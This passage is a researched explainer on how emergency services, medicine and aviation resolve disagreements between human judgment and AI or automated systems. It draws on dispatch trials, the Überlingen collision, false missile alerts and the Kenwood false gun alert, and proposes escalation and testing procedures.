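| AI alone | 80 | 70 | 78 | 82 |
| Human who sees the AI's answer first | 84 | 82 | – | – |
| Human who sees it after an initial assessment | 77 | 66 | 88 | 80 |
| Third assessor if human and AI differ | 87 | 63 | 89 | 85 |

The third assessor did best in three of the four studies, although its lead over an initial assessment in the X-ray study was too small to be meaningful. Two studies didn't test showing the AI's answer first. In the heart-trace study, the third assessor did better than the other procedures tested but worse than the AI alone.

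Their formula explains the poor result. If humans are right with probability H and the AI with probability A, the share of correct decisions is:

H × A + H × (1 − A) × H + (1 − H) × A × H

The three terms cover the cases where the human and the AI are both right, where only the human is right and the third assessor sides with the human, and where only the AI is right and the third assessor sides with the AI. Their sum is 87% for the knee scans and 64% for the heart traces, where people were right 54% of the time. A third assessor who does little better than chance will often overrule a correct AI.

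The formula also assumes that everyone's errors are independent. It predicted 89% for endoscopy, but the actual figure was 85%, perhaps because the cases that misled one doctor tended to mislead others too.

Cabitza and colleagues simulated a third assessor by picking another participant's recorded answer at random. That participant had judged the case without knowing that anyone disagreed. In a control room, a supervisor called over to settle a dispute may hear the dispatcher's opinion first and be swayed by it. Keeping both earlier answers from her until she has judged the case would be closer to what the study simulated.

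She would also need time to do this. Humans and the AI disagreed about 32% of the knee scans, so the rule would require a second doctor for nearly one scan in three. Disagreements would be rarer in Copenhagen. If errors were independent, there would be about 4,800 in the 151,000 calls in the earlier table, or eleven a day. A supervisor could handle that number, but she might need half a minute to catch up on each call, and by then the dispatcher might have asked the question that resolves the disagreement.

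Accuracy also gives equal weight to missed events and false alarms, which are seldom equally harmful in an emergency. Before adopting this rule, a service would need to know which of these errors the rule reduces.

### When the AI ranks patients better than people do

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the other randomised dispatch trial, from Sweden, in which a risk score helped dispatchers decide who should get the next free ambulance. Two control rooms used the score for adults whom nurses had given a low priority. When several were waiting, the dispatcher selected them on the screen. In half the cases, chosen at random, the screen marked the patient with the highest score. The dispatcher then consulted the nurses and could choose someone else.

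The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen patient had the worst early warning score or tied for it. The score is based on vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of 660 situations when they saw the marking and in 62.5% of 585 when they didn't. The task was hard even with the marking, since choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time.

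In Copenhagen, most of the alerts that dispatchers ignored were false. In Sweden, the overrides seem to have made the results worse. Dispatchers followed the software's marking 80.9% of the time, and Spangler and colleagues estimate that always following it would have raised the share of correct choices by 3.9 points, to 72.2%. That would mean the software was right about 20 points more often than the dispatchers when they overrode it. The researchers did this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

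The screen also showed the model's confidence. The model's choice was correct 78.5% of the time when confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low, but dispatchers followed it about equally often, 81.7% and 80.3% of the time. The researchers calculated that using the model's choice at high confidence and the dispatcher's at low confidence would have given the correct choice 71.8% of the time, almost as often as always following the model. A service could adopt this as a rule instead of relying on dispatchers to adjust their trust.

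Some of the disagreement was probably about what "most urgent" means. The model was more likely than dispatchers to prioritise patients with breathing difficulty or fever, which affect the vital signs in the early warning score the researchers used to judge the choice. A dispatcher may have worried about something the score doesn't measure. However, the software also improved the ranking on a broader measure that included hospital admission and death, from 63.0% to 69.6%, so differing definitions are unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

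The main result is fragile. The researchers stopped the trial before reaching their planned 1,500 situations, and they report that changing only the random numbers used to fill in missing data could make the result lose statistical significance. The group with the marking also had more situations than chance would normally produce, possibly because dispatchers pressed the button again when no marking appeared.

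Ranking is a favourable task for machine priority because following the software changes the order in which patients get help without sending any extra ambulances. The patients in this trial were also low-priority cases, so the result doesn't justify letting software rank people who may be dying.

### Überlingen and the rule for pilots

Aviation has a firm rule for some disagreements between a person and a machine, but it took a collision to get it adopted worldwide. The machine is TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that follows fixed rules and isn't AI in the usual sense. It warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems likely, issues a command to climb or descend.

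On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were both flying at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, reconstructs the last minute before they collided. At 21:34:42, the onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, warned both crews of traffic. Seven seconds later, the air traffic controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly. At 21:34:56, just as its crew began to descend, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

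The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS command. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the command to climb, and the instructor in charge replied, "He is guiding us down." The controller repeated his instruction to descend. The Boeing's crew reported their own descent to him at 21:35:19, and the aircraft collided 13 seconds later at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The inquiry found that the controller noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew acted against the TCAS command. It also blamed TCAS rules that were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". For years, the air navigation company had tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights while the other rested.

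The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. A rule to follow TCAS, or a rule to follow the controller, would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had kept to it. If both had obeyed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If both had obeyed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, because he hadn't told it to descend, and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

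A near miss over Japan in January 2001 had given warning of the danger before the Überlingen collision. Albright, a pilot, writes in *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937* that a trainee controller's instructions conflicted with TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, and two airliners carrying 677 people came within 35 feet of each other. According to Albright, US rules already required pilots to follow TCAS in such a conflict, while the rules of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, did not cover it. *Überlingen*, a blog post by the aviation company MiGFlug, reports that ICAO changed its rules in November 2003 so that a TCAS command takes precedence over a controller's instruction.

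Giving TCAS priority makes sense because it can warn both crews when the controller is busy or late, and it coordinates its commands to the two aircraft. Crews also have no time to discuss who is right. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds between the command to climb and the collision.

Emergency services, like pilots, need a common rule for which assessment to follow when the AI and the human disagree. Suppose the AI forecasts that a fire will turn south, but the commander expects it to turn north. If the sheriff follows the forecast and sends residents north while the commander closes the north road, residents may be trapped. The sheriff and the commander need to act on the same assessment, even if it later proves to be the worse one. But a fire-spread model works from far less reliable information than two aircraft exchanging signals, so Überlingen is a poor argument for letting such a model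 overrule a commander.

### Who should prevail

The strongest argument for letting the human decide is that a person can find out things that aren't in the software's data. A dispatcher can ask another question, and a commander can see embers landing in the town. When real threats are rare, most disputed alerts will also be false, as they were in Copenhagen. Lee and colleagues recommend that dispatchers keep the final decision and the power to override the software, with an agreed fallback for when its output is uncertain, the audio is incomplete, the system is down, or the dispatcher and the software disagree. They also recommend that services record the AI's output, any override and the final decision.

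Giving the human's judgment priority can leave a service paying for software that hardly affects its decisions. If dispatchers override the software when it is right, they waste the accuracy that justified buying it. They may also override it for poor reasons, such as reluctance to change an answer they have already given.

The case for giving the machine priority over staff is strongest when the task is narrow, there are only seconds to act, and the software has performed better than people in the same conditions. Earthquake warnings meet the first two criteria. But circumstances can change without the software adjusting, and a person who isn't allowed to intervene can't stop an obvious mistake. Staff therefore need a way to stop the machine when they have direct evidence of a fault, such as a camera pointing at the wrong street, even where the machine normally has priority.

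Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whose assessment to follow. A service needs to know how often each side is right when they disagree, and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a dispatcher and an AI detector each judge whether the same 1,000 calls involve a cardiac arrest. Each is right 95% of the time, and they disagree on 40 calls. Each must then be right on 20 of the 40, so neither deserves priority on accuracy alone. But if the dispatcher's 20 errors are all needless ambulances and the detector's are all missed cardiac arrests, the service should usually send an ambulance when they disagree.

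A service can use different rules for different steps. In the town's protocol, the buses could go on standby if either forecast reaches 2%, because standby costs little. At 16:00, either forecast reaching 5% could be enough to evacuate, because the protocol treats a missed fire as far worse than an unnecessary evacuation. The service would then need to check the officer's past forecasts too, since a person's "5%" is no more likely to be calibrated than raw software output. This arrangement is a proposal and still needs testing.

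At 14:45, before choosing between the two forecasts, the officer enters the commander's wind report and runs the model again. If the new forecast is 20%, both figures are above the threshold for evacuating now, and she can call the sheriff. If it is still 10%, the wind doesn't explain the difference, and she should ask the commander what else would have to be true for the fire to reach the town.

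## Automatic escalation with a time limit

Suppose it is 14:47 and the second run of the model still gives the fire a 10% chance of reaching the town. The duty officer's estimate is 25%, and the commander can't explain the difference. She should evacuate now if the duty officer is right, but wait for the drone's 15:10 report if the model is. If she keeps studying the map until the report arrives, she will have waited even though nobody decided to wait.

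Escalation passes a decision to another person or level because a set condition is met. A time limit keeps the decision from stalling there too. The procedure can be short:

1. Compare the two assessments. If they call for the same action, take it. If not, go on.
2. Check what each possible mistake would cost and how much time is left. If a quick, harmless step would settle the question, take it first. If nobody else has time to look, go straight to the default action, which is what happens if nobody decides in time.
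3. Start a clock and show everyone involved when it ends.
4. Alert one named person, who must acknowledge the alert. If she doesn't, alert her named deputy.
5. Meanwhile, take steps that are easy to undo.
6. Carry out her decision. If the clock runs out first, carry out the default action.
7. Tell everyone who received the alert how it ended, including anyone they passed it to, and keep trying until each person confirms.

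This sequence is a design proposal. Breast screening and missile warning have used parts of it, but no emergency service seems to have run a trial of the whole sequence.

In the town, the named person should be the sheriff, because he can order the evacuation. A more senior analyst might judge the forecasts better but would then need time to persuade the sheriff. The buses are already on standby, so the officer can ring him at 14:48, give him both figures and tell him when the time limit expires.

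Step 4 needs a deputy because the sheriff will sometimes miss a call. If the sheriff and deputy each answer 80% of calls within two minutes, and they miss calls for unrelated reasons, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them will answer in that time. Having a deputy doesn't help if both are in the same valley without a signal.

### Setting the clock

The time limit must expire while the default action can still help. The last safe time to order the evacuation is 16:00, but the dispute at 14:47 is about whether to leave before the drone reports. A limit of 15:10 would be too late to decide this, because the drone would have reported by then. A limit of 14:55 gives the sheriff several minutes to hear both figures and ask questions, and preserves most of the head start from evacuating early.

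A time limit can also be too short. If a supervisor needs thirty seconds to catch up on an emergency call and only twenty remain, she can only guess, so the dispatcher should apply the default action at once. Exercises can help a service choose a sensible limit. If supervisors settle eight in ten disputes within three minutes and hardly any more in the next three, a six-minute limit would mostly delay the default action in the remaining disputes.

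The clock should start when the divergence appears rather than when the supervisor opens the message. Otherwise, an unread message would keep it from starting. A second alert about the same fire shouldn't restart it. If the fire speeds up, the last safe time comes earlier, and the clock may have to end sooner.

### Setting the default

Without an agreed default, what happens after an unanswered alert depends on how someone configured the software or on what the crews were already doing. The default should guard against the worse mistake, taking into account how likely each mistake is.

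The town's earlier figures allow a calculation. Evacuating costs $2 million, delay adds a loss of $10 million if the fire comes, a missed fire costs $40 million and the drone is right nine times in ten. The average costs, in millions of dollars, are:

| | Evacuate now | Wait for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| If 25% is the right forecast | 2.00 | 3.85 |
| If 10% is the right forecast | 2.00 | 1.66 |

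Waiting when 25% is right wastes 1.85, while evacuating when 10% is right wastes only 0.34. The default at 14:55 should therefore be to evacuate, unless the service has reason to think the software's 10% is more than five times as likely to be right as the 25%. The protocol already lets the duty officer give the order if she can't reach the sheriff. If the drone never made mistakes, the two amounts would be 1.0 and 0.8, and the choice of default would matter much less.

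For a weapon alert, the same reasoning can favour a smaller step. If police sent armed officers to every unreviewed alert from the hypothetical weapon detector, they would confront someone harmless about 99 times in 100, and each confrontation could end badly. But doing nothing would be worse when the alert is correct. A better default might be to keep pupils indoors and send a patrol car to wait nearby while a second person checks the live picture.

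The strongest objection is that a default action can give the software more authority than anyone intended. If the software raises an alert, nobody answers and an ambulance leaves, the software has in effect made the decision, and staff had only the chance to veto it. In the EU this could conflict with the AI Act's oversight duties for dispatch, at least as SAPEA interprets them. If the default were to follow the dispatcher's own assessment, a person would remain in charge, but any mistake she had made would also remain. Supervisors may also learn that they can avoid a difficult decision by letting the time limit expire. A service should log every expiry to see how often this happens and on whose shift.

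### A second look in breast screening

Before calling a supervisor, a service can ask the person who made the first assessment to look again. The best evidence for this comes from medicine, in a setting without the time pressure of an emergency.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 463,094 women screened at 12 sites in Germany. Two radiologists independently read each woman's X-rays. If either saw something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decided whether to recall her for more tests. Radiologists could read the images in a viewer with AI. When a radiologist judged the images normal but the AI rated them highly suspicious, a "safety net" marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The radiologist could keep or change the assessment.

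The safety net appeared in 3,959 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group, or 1.5%. Radiologists accepted its suggestion in 1,077 of them. The clinics recalled 541 of these women, and 204 had breast cancer, or about one for every 19 times the safety net appeared.

Roughly 5% of the disputed alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, slightly above the 3.4% of disputed alerts in Copenhagen that were for real cardiac arrests. Following up on a disputed cancer alert takes far fewer resources, since a radiologist spends perhaps a minute looking again, while Copenhagen's dispatchers would have had to send an ambulance and a doctor.

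Counting all 204 cancers overstates the benefit, because the second radiologist might have found some of them anyway. The detection rate was 6.7 cancers per thousand women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, and the recall rate was no higher with AI. But the study wasn't randomised, because radiologists chose when to use the viewer. The researchers adjusted for this, but some bias may remain. The viewer also labelled many examinations as normal, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the safety net.

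Radiologists rejected nearly three quarters of the prompts, much as people in the face-matching experiment who saw only contradicting advice tended to dismiss it. Some of the women whose prompts were rejected may have had cancers that hadn't yet come to light. The radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had labelled normal. A service that asks for a second look only when the software raises an alarm still needs its staff to act on threats that the software rates as harmless.

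A similar prompt for dispatchers could highlight the words in the transcript that suggest a cardiac arrest and include a request to check the patient's breathing again. Responding to it would take longer than a radiologist's second look at an image, because the dispatcher has to get new information from a caller who may be frightened or confused. The benefit is uncertain until a service tests the prompt.

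### The conferences in US missile warning

The United States had a form of tiered escalation for missile warnings long before modern AI. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes three levels. In a Missile Display Conference, duty officers at the main command posts discussed a signal that might be a threat. If they couldn't dismiss it, a Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior officers, who could take precautions to protect aircraft and command posts. A Missile Attack Conference would bring in the president.

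On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, displayed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a test had entered the live warning system. Officers convened a Threat Assessment Conference. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Staff checked directly with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no attack, and determined in about six minutes that the warning was false.

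On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. The warning stations had again detected nothing. A 46-cent computer chip had failed and was putting false missile counts into messages between the command posts. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

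Hart and Goldwater counted 147 first-level conferences and four second-level conferences over 18 months. None of the false alarms reached the third level. Most doubtful signals therefore occupied a few duty officers and no one senior. The precautions were also mostly reversible, since a crew that has started its engines can shut them down.

The check with the stations was especially valuable because it bypassed the computers that had gone wrong. If officers had only asked a second command post, its screen might have shown the same false missiles. Likewise, a supervisor called to settle a dispute about a smoke alert should look at another camera or ring someone nearby, instead of only re-examining the first image.

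But this record doesn't establish whether the conferences would have worked quickly enough in a real attack, because there wasn't one. Missiles launched from submarines might have arrived within about ten minutes, and six minutes of checking would have used up most of that. Even reversible steps carried risk, because the Soviet Union might have noticed American bombers preparing to take off and readied its own forces. The system also relied on trained officers in constantly staffed command posts. An emergency management office with one employee can't copy that, though it could arrange for a regional control room to be the next level.

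### When there are more disputes than supervisors can handle

Escalation takes a supervisor's time. Suppose a control room receives 30 alerts an hour, people and software disagree about 20% of them, and the supervisor needs four minutes to settle each dispute. The supervisor then has six disputes to settle an hour, which take 24 minutes. If a storm triples the alerts to 90 an hour, the supervisor has 18 disputes an hour, which take 72 minutes.

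Problems begin well before the hour is full. The table assumes that disputes arrive at random and each takes exactly four minutes.

| Alerts per hour | Disputes per hour | Minutes of work per hour | Average wait before the supervisor starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 24 | 1.3 minutes |
| 60 | 12 | 48 | 8 minutes |
| 90 | 18 | 72 | Keeps growing, by about 12 minutes each hour |

Doubling the alerts makes the wait six times as long, even though the supervisor still has 12 minutes free in an average hour. This is because disputes come in clusters, and she can't use quiet minutes to resolve disputes that haven't arrived yet. With a five-minute limit, many disputes would expire before she could open them. At 90 alerts an hour, she falls further behind for as long as the storm lasts.

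A real disaster could be worse, because software may make more mistakes in unusual conditions, which would produce more disputes. If the share of disputed alerts rose from 20% to 30%, 90 alerts an hour would create 108 minutes of work. The supervisor would also have other work to do.

If she takes disputes in the order they arrived, she can end up reviewing one whose time limit has already passed while the next one expires. She would then work the whole hour without affecting any outcome. The system should remove expired disputes from her queue after applying the default. She could then settle up to 15 of the 18 disputes an hour, leaving at least three to the default. Putting the dispute with the least time left first also helps, provided there is still enough time to review it, but neither change increases the number she can review in an hour.

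The obvious remedy is a second supervisor. Two people could keep up, since they have 120 minutes an hour between them for 72 minutes of work. The expense is harder to justify on an ordinary day, when the work would fill only a fifth of their time. A service could keep the second supervisor on call, but it should call her in when a storm is forecast or the queue starts to grow, because she will arrive too late if it waits until the queue is long. A neighbouring control room could take some disputes instead, although its staff may not know the area and the same storm may be overloading them with calls too.

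If the supervisor cut each review from four minutes to three, 18 disputes would take 54 minutes, but by the same calculation the average wait would still be more than 13 minutes. Hurrying would also make her more likely to accept whichever assessment she saw first.

Sending her fewer disputes is more effective. If dispatchers could settle half the disputes themselves with a quick, harmless step, such as asking another question or checking a second camera, the supervisor would have nine disputes and 36 minutes of work. The average wait to reach her would fall to three minutes. But dispatchers also get busier in a storm, and some of the disputes they settle alone would have benefited from a second opinion.

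Staff can handle many alerts if they can settle each one on the spot, as they do with school weapon scanners. Baltimore City uses scanners made by Evolv at the entrances of 27 high schools. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, about 30% of the 14,000 entries each morning trigger an alert. That is some 4,200 alerts, or about 155 per school, nearly all for items such as laptops and drink cans. School officials said the scanners had found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one.

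Staff at the door can look in a bag and let the pupil through. If they passed even one alert in twenty to a central supervisor who needed four minutes for each, she would have 14 hours of work from a single morning. The bag checks would still take more than an hour of staff time at each school every day, at half a minute per bag, and staff could develop alarm fatigue.

A control room should also decide in advance when to stop escalating less serious disputes. If the wait for a supervisor exceeds the time limit, dispatchers could apply the default to disputes about minor fires and reserve the supervisor for threats to life. This rule reduces human review when the software may be least reliable, but without it, the length of the queue determines which disputes are reviewed.

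The defaults may need to change in a disaster. Sending an engine to every unresolved smoke alert is reasonable when ten engines are free, but when only one is left, sending it to a cloud of dust could leave a burning house without help. The written protocol can include a second set of defaults for disasters and name the person who may switch to them.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, staff reviewed a false weapon alert quickly and cancelled it correctly. Armed police came anyway.

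In 2023, the county's school system, which is separate from Baltimore City's, introduced software from the company Omnilert that looks for guns in images from existing security cameras. Omnilert's staff check what the software flags and forward anything that might be a gun. The school system's safety staff then validate or cancel the alert, and notify the police only if they validate it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that other administrators receive alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes".

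On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was waiting outside with friends after football practice, holding a bag of crisps. The times below come from the school system's update, except the 7:21 dispatch, which comes from the students' later legal complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
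| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The student told WMAR-2 News, in *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. The officers found no gun. The complaint alleges that officers handcuffed and searched him and his three friends, but CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that police detained all four and searched one.

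Maryland's Inspector General for Education published a report on the incident in November 2025, and the fullest account of it is in The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. The software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand as well as the crisp bag. His hand was near his hip and held an object that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. According to the complaint, the software gave a 90% probability that the object was a gun. An Omnilert reviewer then forwarded the image. The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, which considers objects and not a person's race, but the student's grandfather still believes race played a part.

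The principal opened the alert from a text message on her phone, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal told investigators that she had watched the video, tried to contact the safety staff and spoken to police before noticing the cancellation. By then the police had cleared the school grounds.

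Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police. Investigators couldn't confirm that staff had received the in-person training reportedly held before the system went live, because nobody supplied attendance records. There had been only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training, although an online course was available. WMAR-2 News reports that the inspector general also found that the school system loses control of alert notifications once police become involved.

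The inspector general recommended that the safety department review how many people receive alerts, that staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages, and that senior school staff and police train together twice a year. The school system replied that the report confirmed its own account of the incident and that it would adopt the recommendations. It had already retrained all administrators and its police partners that November, and it had reminded school resource officers of the after-hours procedure. The October update had also told administrators to contact the head of school safety or the head of schools directly if they had concerns.

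### Why the cancellation failed

Reviewer workload is an unlikely explanation, since the reviewers finished within two minutes. The students' lawyer claimed in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the county has 12 false positives a day. Even if he is right, that averages one every two hours across the county, or about one every two weeks at each of its 165 schools. A principal might therefore see too few alerts to become familiar with the procedure.

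So few of Omnilert's alerts needed police that everyone should have been cautious. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports the inspector general's finding that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that then reached the schools needed police, which is fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags. Some of the other alerts weren't mistakes, because they involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. But an alert that staff had already cancelled was even less likely to justify an armed response.

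The principal's copy of the alert looked as urgent at 7:17 as it had at 7:04. According to the complaint, she sent a screenshot to the school resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. A screenshot doesn't update when an alert is cancelled, and the cancellation notice went to the original recipients, so it wouldn't automatically have reached anyone who had only the screenshot. A police representative had helped cancel the alert, and ten people in the police department had received it, but the officers who went to the school were still responding to a report of a weapon.

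Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that everyone who received the alert was notified of the cancellation. This is compatible with the principal's account, because a message can reach a phone and go unread. Step 7 of the procedure therefore requires each recipient to confirm the result.

Cutting the number of recipients would help with this. If each recipient independently has a 90% chance of confirming a cancellation within a minute, all 15 would do so only 21% of the time, so someone would usually have to chase at least one person. With five recipients, all would confirm 59% of the time. However, leaving principals off the first alert means they would hear about a real gun two minutes later, and the principal may be the person best placed to move pupils away from it. A compromise would be to tell the principal at once that safety staff are reviewing an image, but to send her the image only if they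 validate the alert.

Training seems a weaker remedy because it wouldn't stop an enlarged image from covering a text message. A trained principal would be more likely to call the safety staff first, but this principal did try to contact them. Using the app, as the inspector general suggested, would help only if the app keeps the cancellation visible while someone zooms in. Writing "CANCELLED 7:06" across the image would be safer, and a forwarded alert could contain a link to its current status instead of a fixed picture.

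The students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and several officials on 17 November 2026. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which helps represent the students, proposes in *Omnilert* that alert systems log cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers. The court hasn't ruled on the group's allegations, but the proposal directly addresses the failure at Kenwood. A dispatcher who looked up the alert at 7:17 would have found that staff had cancelled it 11 minutes earlier. The check should take seconds if the two systems are connected. If the connection is down and dispatchers can't reach the reviewers, they should still send officers.

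The group also wants designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This rule works better if it covers only the evidence the reviewers have already examined. They had already judged the image sent at 7:17 harmless, so forwarding it gave the police no new reason to come. Applying the rule to new evidence would be dangerous, because a principal who sees a gun through her window must be able to call the police without asking whoever cancelled an alert ten minutes earlier. A fresh sighting should count as a new report with its own time limit.

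Omnilert has apologised to the students and now says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". That rule is right for a case like Kenwood, but reviewers can also mistakenly cancel an alert about a real threat, so new evidence must be able to restart the procedure.

At VOLT AI, a competitor of Omnilert, a person confirms a threat before the system alerts a school or the emergency number. Its founder said in The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools* that he didn't believe an incident like Kenwood would happen with his system. It might well forward fewer false alarms, but Omnilert's staff had also checked the Kenwood image before the school system received it. VOLT's reviewers can make mistakes too, so schools that use it will also need a way to withdraw an alert from everyone who has seen it.

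## Testing the procedure before it is needed

Staff at Kenwood learned during a real alert that a principal could miss a cancellation, which an exercise might have shown them earlier. The organisers could have sent a test alert, cancelled it after two minutes and then rung all fifteen recipients to ask whether it was still in effect.

That kind of test covers the people and the written procedure as well as the software. *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, calls for significant evaluation of how AI affects a centre's daily operation, security, resilience and links with other systems.

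### Five stages of testing

The stages below run from the safest test to the riskiest. The sequence is a proposal, and each service would need to set its own conditions for moving to the next stage, preferably before it sees any results.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Move on when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past incidents | How often the software would have been right, and how early | How staff would have reacted | Alerts come early enough to act on, and probabilities match what happened |
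| Shadow mode | Number of alerts, delays, broken data feeds | How staff would have reacted | Live results match the replay, and staff could handle the alerts |
| Tabletop exercise | Steps that are missing, or that nobody has the authority to take | How long each step takes | Every step has a named person and a deputy |
| Full exercise | Whether staff can finish each step in time | Rare failures | Crews handle each planted fault within the time limit |
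| Limited live use | How staff treat real alerts | Performance on kinds of incident left out | Results hold up over an agreed number of real cases |

In a replay, the software should receive only the information that was available at the time. Dispatchers correct addresses afterwards and weather services revise their readings, so a corrected record makes the software look better than it would have been. The replay should also use incidents that weren't in the training data, preferably from the service's own area. Most of the dispatch models in Lee and colleagues' review were never tested on another service's calls.

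Shadow mode means running the software on live cases without showing its output to the people deciding. It would probably expose a problem like Copenhagen's overloaded servers before anyone depended on the alerts. Checking whether each alert was right is harder. *Shadow Traffic for AI Systems* (2026), a software engineering blog post on tianpan.co, points out that most live cases have no known answer to compare with. It suggests having a second AI model judge the output, or measuring how similar two texts are in meaning. Neither method is good enough for an emergency call. Two summaries that differ only in whether the patient "is breathing" or "is not breathing" could easily count as similar because they share almost every word.

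The service needs ambulance and hospital records, including those for calls the software didn't flag. If it follows up only the alerts, it will find the false alarms but not the events the software missed.

Collecting enough cases to measure the software's sensitivity can take months. At seven cardiac arrests per thousand calls, a control room with 200 calls a day gets about ten arrests a week, or 100 in ten weeks. If the software flags 85 of those 100, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 77% to 91%. A small town might wait decades for enough wildfires for the same calculation, so it would have to pool its records with other places.

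In a tabletop exercise, staff sit together and talk through an invented incident. It takes an afternoon and can expose gaps like the one in Hawaii's missile checklist, which had no step for a false alert. But people tend to describe what they ought to do, and they won't discover that the sheriff's number is out of date unless someone calls it. In a full exercise, staff make the calls, using their normal equipment under time pressure. Hawaii's false alert began as a drill, so the exercise version of the alerting software should have no connection to the public's phones.

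Exercises are good for finding faults, but it takes many of them to show that a procedure is reliable. If a crew delivers a cancellation correctly in ten exercises out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in four. It would take about 60 successes in a row to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 5%.

Limited live use confines the software to one kind of case. *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026) describes a 911 centre that uses an AI triage tool only for calls about motor vehicle accidents. The agency says the tool passes emergencies to a human dispatcher. It also calls the tool a success at saving scarce staff time, but that is its own judgement. A service running such a trial would also want to know how many emergency callers the tool failed to pass on, and how long the rest waited for a dispatcher.

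### The PNNL exercises of 2025

*Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Betzsold, Otte and colleagues, 2025) reports on three technology exercises for emergency operations centres that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, held in spring 2025. The participants were emergency managers and people from fire services, police, the Coast Guard, utilities, universities and hospitals. The exercise in Nashua, New Hampshire, was about AI; the one in Boulder, Colorado, was about sharing information; and the one in Seattle was about working with outside organisations.

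These were design workshops, despite the name. Small groups first listed what any solution must achieve and avoid, then worked out which problems caused them the most trouble. Over lunch, they saw presentations of existing technology. In the afternoon, they built imaginary tools from cards that described what a tool could do, what it would look like and how people would control it. Participants had to argue for each card they played. Each group then discussed how its tool might help, and how it might fail or be misused.

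The result was 13 descriptions, two of them incomplete, of tools that don't yet exist in that form. One tool would fill in draft public warnings with live data for a person to approve. Its designers worried that staff who trusted the drafts too much would send false alerts without checking them. Another would combine risk information from neighbouring areas.

A Boulder group wanted staff to look up risk information when they needed it, because notifications would overwhelm them, but the Seattle group wanted its warning tool to push suggestions to staff. Both may be right, since a planner has time to search and a duty officer during a fire often doesn't. Only a timed trial could show how many suggestions an officer can use.

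Participants' most common reason for not adopting a particular tool was poor understanding of how to use it. They expected people to be reluctant to use software reserved for disasters, and wanted it to be part of everyday work. They compared AI to a capable intern whose work a supervisor checks before it takes effect.

These are useful opinions from people who would have to use the tools, but nobody tried a tool on an incident. The groups were also discussing mitigation, the long-term work of reducing damage from future disasters, so almost nothing in the exercises involved a short decision window. PNNL invited people from its own network and chose host cities that already knew the programme. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), the programme's later summary, also describes the exercises as brainstorming. In the table above, the exercises would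 fall before the first stage of testing.

### The study behind "39% more accurate"

*Structured AI decision-making in disaster management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI with a structured decision framework was right 88% of the time, compared with 63.34% for people with disaster experience. The difference is about 25 percentage points. The paper also describes the AI as 38.93% more accurate, which is the same difference as a share of the human score.

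Each "disaster" was a sequence of five labelling tasks. In the first three, the participant saw a tweet with a picture and had to say whether it was informative, what kind of humanitarian need it showed and how severe the damage was. In the last two, the participant assessed damage in a satellite image and a drone image. The correct answer was the label in an existing research dataset.

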